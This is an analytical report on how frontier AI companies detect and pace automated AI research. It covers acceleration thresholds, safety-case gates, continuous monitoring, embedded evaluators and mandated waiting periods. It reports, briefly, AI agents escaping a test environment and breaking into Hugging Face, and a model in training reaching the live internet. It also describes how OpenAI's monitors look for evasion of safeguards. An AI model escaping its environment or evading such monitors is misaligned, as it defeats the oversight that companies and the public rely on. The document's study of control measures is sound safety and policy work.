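A company can also treat acceleration itself as the warning sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for automated AI research, but with very different thresholds.

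| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed required | Twice the baseline | Five times the baseline |
| Baseline | The expected rate, and the fastest rate over at least three generations, without significant help from AI | Progress in 2024 |
| Duration | None stated; an expected doubling also counts | Several months |
| Cause | Plausibly the automation of research or engineering | None stated |
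| Further condition | Continuing the trend seems likely to bring more acceleration | None |
| Alternative route | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | A superhuman research agent |

Crossing the thresholds also has different consequences. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic recommends that all developers who reach its threshold make a strong case that their systems are safe, but it commits to delaying its own work only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building a similar model. A company can more easily accept a low threshold if crossing it doesn't automatically stop development.

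OpenAI also has a lower threshold for self-improvement, called High. A model reaches it when its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI describes this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, but the only safeguard it requires at this level is tighter security.

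Anthropic's condition about the cause of acceleration helps prevent false alarms. Under a rule based on speed alone, a company could have mistaken the faster progress that came with reasoning models in 2024 for the start of an intelligence explosion.

Another part of Anthropic's definition is more debatable. In July 2026 the company clarified that its threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose AI makes research three times as productive, but new ideas become three times as hard to find. The pace stays the same, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue. That may be true, but the company would by then depend on AI for most of its progress, and one further improvement in AI could make progress accelerate.

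Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and July. It also suggests adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder consequences. OpenAI's version may also change in the rewrite the company announced in August.

### How much progress happens before the alarm?

A single test can show what a model can do, but measuring a rate of progress takes at least two tests some time apart. If the rate must also be sustained, the company has to let the fast progress continue to confirm it. A sustained rate is therefore a lagging indicator, and OpenAI labels it as one in its framework.

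OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks. At a fifth of that speed, the step would take 20 weeks. If "several months" means six months, OpenAI could build six generations of models at the four-week pace before getting this warning.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post published in 2026, estimates that about three years of progress could pass first. It assumes that progress jumps straight to five times its normal speed and stays there for six months. That would produce two and a half years of progress, and three years' worth would take a little over seven months.

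The estimate is too low because it assumes a sudden jump. If progress sped up steadily from one to five times its normal rate over the preceding six months, that period would add a year and a half of normal progress, for a total of four years. If "several months" means only three, the total without a build-up is 15 months. Three years is a fair middle estimate for such a vague rule. Even two and a half years of progress at the baseline rate would multiply effective compute 243-fold, far more than a sixfold buffer would cover.

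### Why wait for confirmation?

Progress is uneven, and a company that halted development after every month of fast progress would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. Opus 4.6 scored 6 points more than Opus 4.5 after 73 days, a rate of 30 points a year, or exactly twice the trend. The next generation, Fable 5, took 124 days to add 5.4 points, or about 16 a year. A rule that required only one fast generation would have triggered the alarm in February 2026 and cancelled it in June.

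The wait needed to rule out chance depends on how fast progress has become. Let g be the normal monthly gain in score, k the speed-up, and e the extra gain that would be too large to put down to measurement error. The company then needs about

e / (g × (k − 1)) months.

Epoch AI's index normally rises 1.25 points a month. Suppose the company would be convinced that progress had sped up once the index rose 5 points above that trend, which is a reasonable threshold given how imprecise the scores are. A doubling of speed would then take four months to confirm, during which AI would make eight months of normal progress. A fivefold speed-up would take one month to confirm, during which AI would make five months of normal progress.

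It therefore makes sense to require that a doubling persist before raising the alarm, but much less sense to require this of a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI might want evidence from more than one new model, but at four weeks per generation, it would have two within two months. By then, AI would have made ten months of progress at the previous pace, compared with 30 if OpenAI waited six months.

The critical post also argues that nobody could apply OpenAI's rule consistently, because the framework doesn't define a generation or say how to compare one with another. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be hard to distinguish from error. This slightly overstates the problem, because much of the uncertainty is about the absolute rate, and a company that measured progress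 the same way throughout could detect a fivefold change without knowing that rate exactly.

The post proposes a simpler rule, under which an independent body would order a halt when METR's 50% time horizon reached two months, or roughly 330 hours of full-time work. This would be clearer, but METR can't yet measure time horizons that long. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored cheating, so they don't show whether the model was close to the proposed limit.

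### A yardstick that developers can read during training

*People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, proposed basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Developers can calculate it for every saved copy of a model in training, so they would not have to wait until training ends.

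The proposal followed a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how monitoring must improve before each threshold. OpenAI also published its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

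Perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, the same weakness Larsen found in Anthropic's first measure of effective compute. TechCrunch reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity has this weakness and that results are hard to compare between companies. The published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity could show within days that training itself had become more efficient, but it could miss an intelligence explosion driven by post-training.

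### Measures that could move first

AI systems would have to take over AI research work before an explosion showed up in new models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track this process and its effect on human oversight. The table gives the paper's feasibility rating for each one. The third column is an inference from how a company would collect the data.

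| Measure | Feasibility | Could a company read it weekly? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Yes, with automated tests | Tests are tidier than real research |
| AI compared with people and with mixed teams | Moderate | No, it needs skilled participants | Results depend on who takes part |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Yes, once the company has built the tests | Staged sabotage may be unrealistic |
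| Misalignment tests | High | Yes | Models may recognise a test |
| Fall in compute needed for a given result | Moderate to high | Rarely, it may need new training runs | Hard to tell what caused the gain |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Possibly, but staff would tire of them | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's role in major decisions | Low to moderate | Only when such decisions arise | Staff may understate AI's role |
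| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Yes, with tracking software | Privacy, and time is not output |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Partly, some defects surface much later | Companies may define defects differently |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Yes, with continuous monitoring | AI may hide its attempts |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Yes, but it changes slowly | Hiring has many other causes |
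| How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | Yes | Efficiency gains can mask a change |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | No, it follows the accounts | Larger training runs also raise it |
| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Yes, as permissions change | Practice may differ from the rules |

Two of the weekly measures, the share of compute going to internal use and the permissions given to AI systems, look especially useful for detecting a fast intelligence explosion. A company that hands research to large numbers of AI systems has to run them on its own chips, so the internal share of compute should rise within days. It also has to let those systems take actions such as starting training runs without asking. A change in permissions would come before the work it allows, so it is one of the few signs that could give advance warning, though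 staff might grant exceptions informally.

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, though, many of the 14 measures are lagging, because they record automation that has already happened. Test scores are a leading sign, but nobody knows precisely how they translate into automation at a company. Headcount could even be misleading. People become more valuable when AI can do all but a few tasks, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it needed no researchers.

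The last step of automation may also barely change the measured share of research done by AI. Suppose AI does 95% of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 20 times as fast as before, limited only by the human work. When AI takes over that work too, its measured share rises by only five percentage points, but this limit on speed is removed.

### Anthropic's automation index

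In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. In the same month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

The two findings fit together. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

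1 / (1 − s).

If the work Claude leads took no time and Claude didn't help with the rest, a 26% share would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.35. Doubling the speed would take a 50% share, and reaching OpenAI's fivefold threshold would take 80%. Neither assumption is true, but the calculation shows how measuring the share of automated work could give a warning well before a threshold based on speed.

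How much warning it gives depends on how often the company measures. If the share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it reaches 50% in February 2027. If it follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, slow at first and steepest in the middle, it would have reached 50% by October 2026. Two readings six months apart fit both paths, but weekly readings could have shown by early autumn which one the share was following.

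Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. This makes it easy to take frequent readings, but a new version of Claude might classify the same work differently, so the index could change even if the research didn't. Anthropic also decides what counts as leading. Other companies might define it differently, so a figure of 26% at one could mean something different at another.

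The finding about speed also depended on a close judgement. By the end of November, METR had estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, and Anthropic had declared its threshold met. At that speed, thirteen months produce about two years of normal progress. METR's figure is an average, so much of the acceleration may have come late in the period, but progress probably still began to speed up many months before the declaration.

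Companies might also understate automation in these figures for fear of government intervention, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns, or exaggerate it to impress investors. The critical post on OpenAI's threshold notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside organisation had evaluated. Outside groups could survey staff under a common protocol and estimate headcount from public sources, but they would need access to the company's internal systems to get weekly data on compute and permissions.

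## What could replace fixed intervals?

A company can notice a warning sign and keep building stronger models until the next scheduled test. To avoid that, it could take each step only after someone has accepted the evidence that the step is safe. It could also monitor its models continuously, or slow its progress enough for periodic tests to keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI tried versions of each approach in the second half of 2026, after their models had attacked other organisations' computers.

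### Making progress wait for the evidence

A gate is a rule that stops a company from starting or continuing a step, such as a large training run or internal deployment, until someone with the power to refuse has accepted the evidence. It delays D, the arrival of the dangerous level, because the company can't get closer to that level during the review. It doesn't shorten T, E or R in the timing condition. If a review takes three months instead of one, the company loses two months, but its models get no closer to the dangerous level.

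Ideally, the evidence would take the form of a safety case, a method from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A company on a testing schedule normally continues unless a test finds a problem, while a company at a gate waits until it can show that continuing is safe. The difference matters most when a result is unclear. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, which would not have stopped a company on a schedule but could have stopped one at a gate.

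OpenAI began to work this way in August 2026. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the wider changes that OpenAI announced on 18 August. The company had stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

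OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold when the company announced these changes. The company was waiting for results from smaller runs, which its researchers used to evaluate how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a general rule that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

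ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which several senior leaders, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and any one of them could veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

The single veto is a good feature. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent, even chance of spotting a serious flaw. If one objection is enough to stop the run, they stop it 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority vote would stop it only half the time. Real reviewers would stop fewer flawed runs with a single veto than this suggests, because they work for the same company and read the same evidence, so they would tend to miss the same flaws.

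By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research, where it runs in sealed environments, to practical use by employees, and another before public release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and it gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the decisions, so some could go ahead without the group checking them.

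*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August on a new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have published. Until it does, the gates are set out mostly in blog posts, which OpenAI can depart from more easily than from a framework that California law requires it to follow.

### Every route to a stronger model

A gate keeps AI progress from outpacing testing only if the company can't improve its AI in some other way while the gate is shut. Besides the obvious routes of pre-training and RL, a company can fine-tune a model, give it better software to work with, run it for longer on each problem, or use it to search for better training methods.

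If approved models continued doing research during a review, the company could apply all their discoveries on the day it passed the review. It would then be using a much more powerful training recipe than the one the reviewers had seen evidence about.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The November stage reviews close much of that gap. But a model can contribute to its successor without leaving the research stage, for example by producing training data or grading another model's work. ITHome reports that the guidelines recommend tracking these uses so that the company can undo their effects if the model turns out to be misaligned. By then, the successor would already have benefited from the model's work.

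Anthropic has left a similar route open. It postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but is continuing smaller-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay still gives Anthropic the time it wanted to improve its security and alignment. However, the January run can use any better methods its researchers find in the meantime, so the delay may hold back the model's abilities by less than six weeks.

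Even with a gate that covered every route, reviewers would have to approve a training run before the resulting model exists, so they would have to predict what the run will produce. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a particular dangerous ability. OpenAI's rule about *continuing* a run eases the problem, since reviewers can examine saved copies of the model along the way. But more frequent checks mean more waiting. Pausing a 100-day run every 20 days for a two-week review would add 56 days.

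Outsiders also have to take the company's word that it met its own standard. When OpenAI announced the August pause, some commenters asked what evidence would let anyone else check. Others suspected that a company could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. A published safety case would address some of these concerns, as long as the company didn't redact the important parts.

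### Watching all the time

Continuous monitoring brings T close to zero because a company no longer waits for a test date to check its models. OpenAI's system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) the model produces. If something looks wrong, automated investigators examine what the model did and any available reasoning, and pass serious cases to staff.

In August this requirement applied to RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI has since extended it to all frontier RL runs and evaluations, and to employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In November OpenAI said it monitored every internal deployment in which a model could use tools.

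OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July attack on Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to that attack.

A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet because of a configuration error. Business Today reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

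OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has also built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies between workloads. The share of the company's total compute is smaller. For example, if the monitored work used 40% of OpenAI's chips, monitoring would take another 8%. A company in a race would notice that loss, but stopping a training run for weeks would set it back much more.

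This system could miss an intelligence explosion because it looks for misbehaviour. According to Help Net Security, its investigators search for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to get around safeguards. They would not flag a model that obeyed every rule while making research five times as fast. To catch an intelligence explosion, a company would also have to search its records for signs that research is being automated, such as a rising share of compute going to AI researchers.

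Anthropic's planned logs of all its critical AI development could show, week by week, how much research is passing from people to models if they record who or what designed each experiment. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has also begun to require staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Work confined to a few clusters should be easier to log. Anthropic would still have to decide in advance what findings in the logs should make it stop.

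### Outsiders inside the company

A company may see a warning and keep quiet about it. Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and OpenAI followed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed that month, encouraged similar steps. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

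OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

| Evaluator | First task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training runs to find faults and improve alignment |
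| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Depending on the task, the evaluators can see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they can talk to the staff responsible. Outsiders rarely get this much access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that it still falls short of the original promise, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, and full access is expensive and annoying to provide.

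The four tasks also concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. As ITPro describes them, none is to measure how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. METR has already made such a measurement at Anthropic, so it is feasible. An evaluator already on site when research starts to accelerate could repeat it every month without first negotiating access.

Embedded evaluators can report a danger, but neither company has given them the power to stop a training run. Amodei wants a law that would give the authorities that power. His proposals would require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and when it releases one. They would also require tests by a government agency or an approved outside body. thezvi supports these ideas but doubts they would have much effect, because a company could write a risk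 report that met the rules but revealed little.

### Slowing the climb

A company or government can also leave the testing schedule alone and lengthen D − W, the time between the warning and the danger. The best-known appeal for this is the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, breaks the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with them.

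Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but they find it less clear how much faster AI would then improve. This doubt matters less because the letter calls for building a brake, not for using it yet. A brake is worth having if there is a fair chance of needing it and it takes a long time to build. International verification probably takes a long time to build, and the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to start preparing for it.

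Anthropic's chief executive went further that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models now, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he proposed that when a frontier model is much more capable than its predecessors, its developer should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait.

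Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. If the company has found the model safe to use internally, it can use it for safety and security work immediately.

This rule is harder to enforce than to state, because someone has to decide what counts as capability research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and better at research. The preferred rule in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a maximum level of risk that outside assessors would enforce. It raises a similar difficulty, because auditors would have to recognise when a company was using AI to automate AI research.

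For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies keep existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) below 1% per month. A company at that limit every month would accumulate a risk of about 11% over a year. An assessor would also probably struggle to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% one. A waiting period is much cruder, but anyone with access to the records can check whether a company observed it.

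Anthropic's delay to pre-training also slows progress slightly. The company is moving more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic intends to wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January, which would make pre-training depend on the improvements rather than on a fixed date.

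### Why not stop alone?

Amodei still regards a full pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

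Anthropic's policy adds that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Its commitments to delay therefore depend on where its competitors stand, for example on clear evidence that no rival is close.

That condition will seldom hold in a close race. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If several companies approached automated research at about the same time, Anthropic's policy would not oblige it to slow down, although this is when rapid progress would be most dangerous. Anthropic has done more than its policy requires by delaying its next model by at least six weeks, which would be half of a three-month lead.

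Not all rivals have slowed down. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's essay, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

thezvi finds the worry about China weaker than Amodei does. He thinks the American lead is larger and that governments have other ways to hold China back. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant company and country joined it. The question is a good one, because the competitive argument applies only to stopping while others continue. If everyone stopped and could check that the others had stopped, the argument would lose its force, and Amodei would have to rely on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies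 can build it safely.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer should pause certain research and tell other developers, who would pause related work as well. They would all resume only after studying the danger, putting precautions in place and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme addresses the fear of falling behind competitors, but it relies on each company to report a result that will halt its own work, and it starts only after a model has failed the evaluations.

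Companies have not yet set up anything like this. In November, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to similar standards, and said that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models reliably. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that the whole field would need shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

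### The case against any slowdown

Some critics reject even a slowdown that everyone joins. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the rules to favour large companies, whose many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

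His concern about the regulator is reasonable. An agency that could extend a waiting period or block a training run would have great power over the industry, and it might use that power for political ends or make mistakes. Amodei proposes that it act under clear procedures, which would limit abuse but not error. The argument about newcomers seems weaker for the waiting period. The wait applies only to models with a large gain in capability at the frontier, so it slows the leaders most and gives everyone else time to catch up.

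Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei himself thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, slowing AI by even a few months would mean many deaths that could have been prevented. Whether a slowdown is justified depends on how much danger it removes, and it would remove very little if nobody used the time to test models or improve safeguards.

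### A new model every month

A hypothetical example makes these approaches easier to compare. A company starts producing a new model every 30 days, using each model to help build the next. Model 1 shows the first sign worth acting on, and Model 4 is dangerous without stronger safeguards. Testing and putting the safeguards in place each take 30 days.

The table shows how long the company might need to prepare its safeguards and how long it has before Model 4 arrives. The last column shows what happens if the company learns to build each model in 15 days.

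| Approach | Safeguards ready, at the latest | Model 4 arrives, 30-day builds | Model 4 arrives, 15-day builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 90 days | Day 150 | Day 90 | Day 45 |
| Continuous oversight | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 45 |
| Gate on every route | Day 60 | Day 210 | Day 165 |
| 14-day wait, test every 90 days | Day 150 | Day 132 | Day 87 |
| 60-day wait, test every 90 days | Day 150 | Day 270 | Day 225 |

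The company has only a one-in-three chance of being ready for Model 4 if it relies on periodic tests alone, because a test has to start within 30 days of the first sign. Continuous oversight leaves 30 days to spare if it checks for new abilities as well as bad behaviour. Continuous oversight fails once the company can build a model in 15 days, because watching one model more closely doesn't slow down work on the next.

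The gate works at both speeds. Model 1 waits 60 days for its review and safeguards, and Models 2 and 3 wait 30 days each for review. Model 4 therefore arrives 120 days later than it would without the gate.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would be too short to make the 90-day schedule work in this example, but the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants in law would be long enough. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of waiting periods, because it assumes that research on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, the company's staff could keep working with the previous model. If that model worked half as fast as the new one, the 60-day wait would delay Model 4 until day 180 with 30-day builds, which is still late enough for the schedule to work.

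A competitor could undo much of this. If a rival is 60 days behind, builds a model every 30 days and has no gate, it reaches Model 4 on day 150, 60 days before the company that waited.
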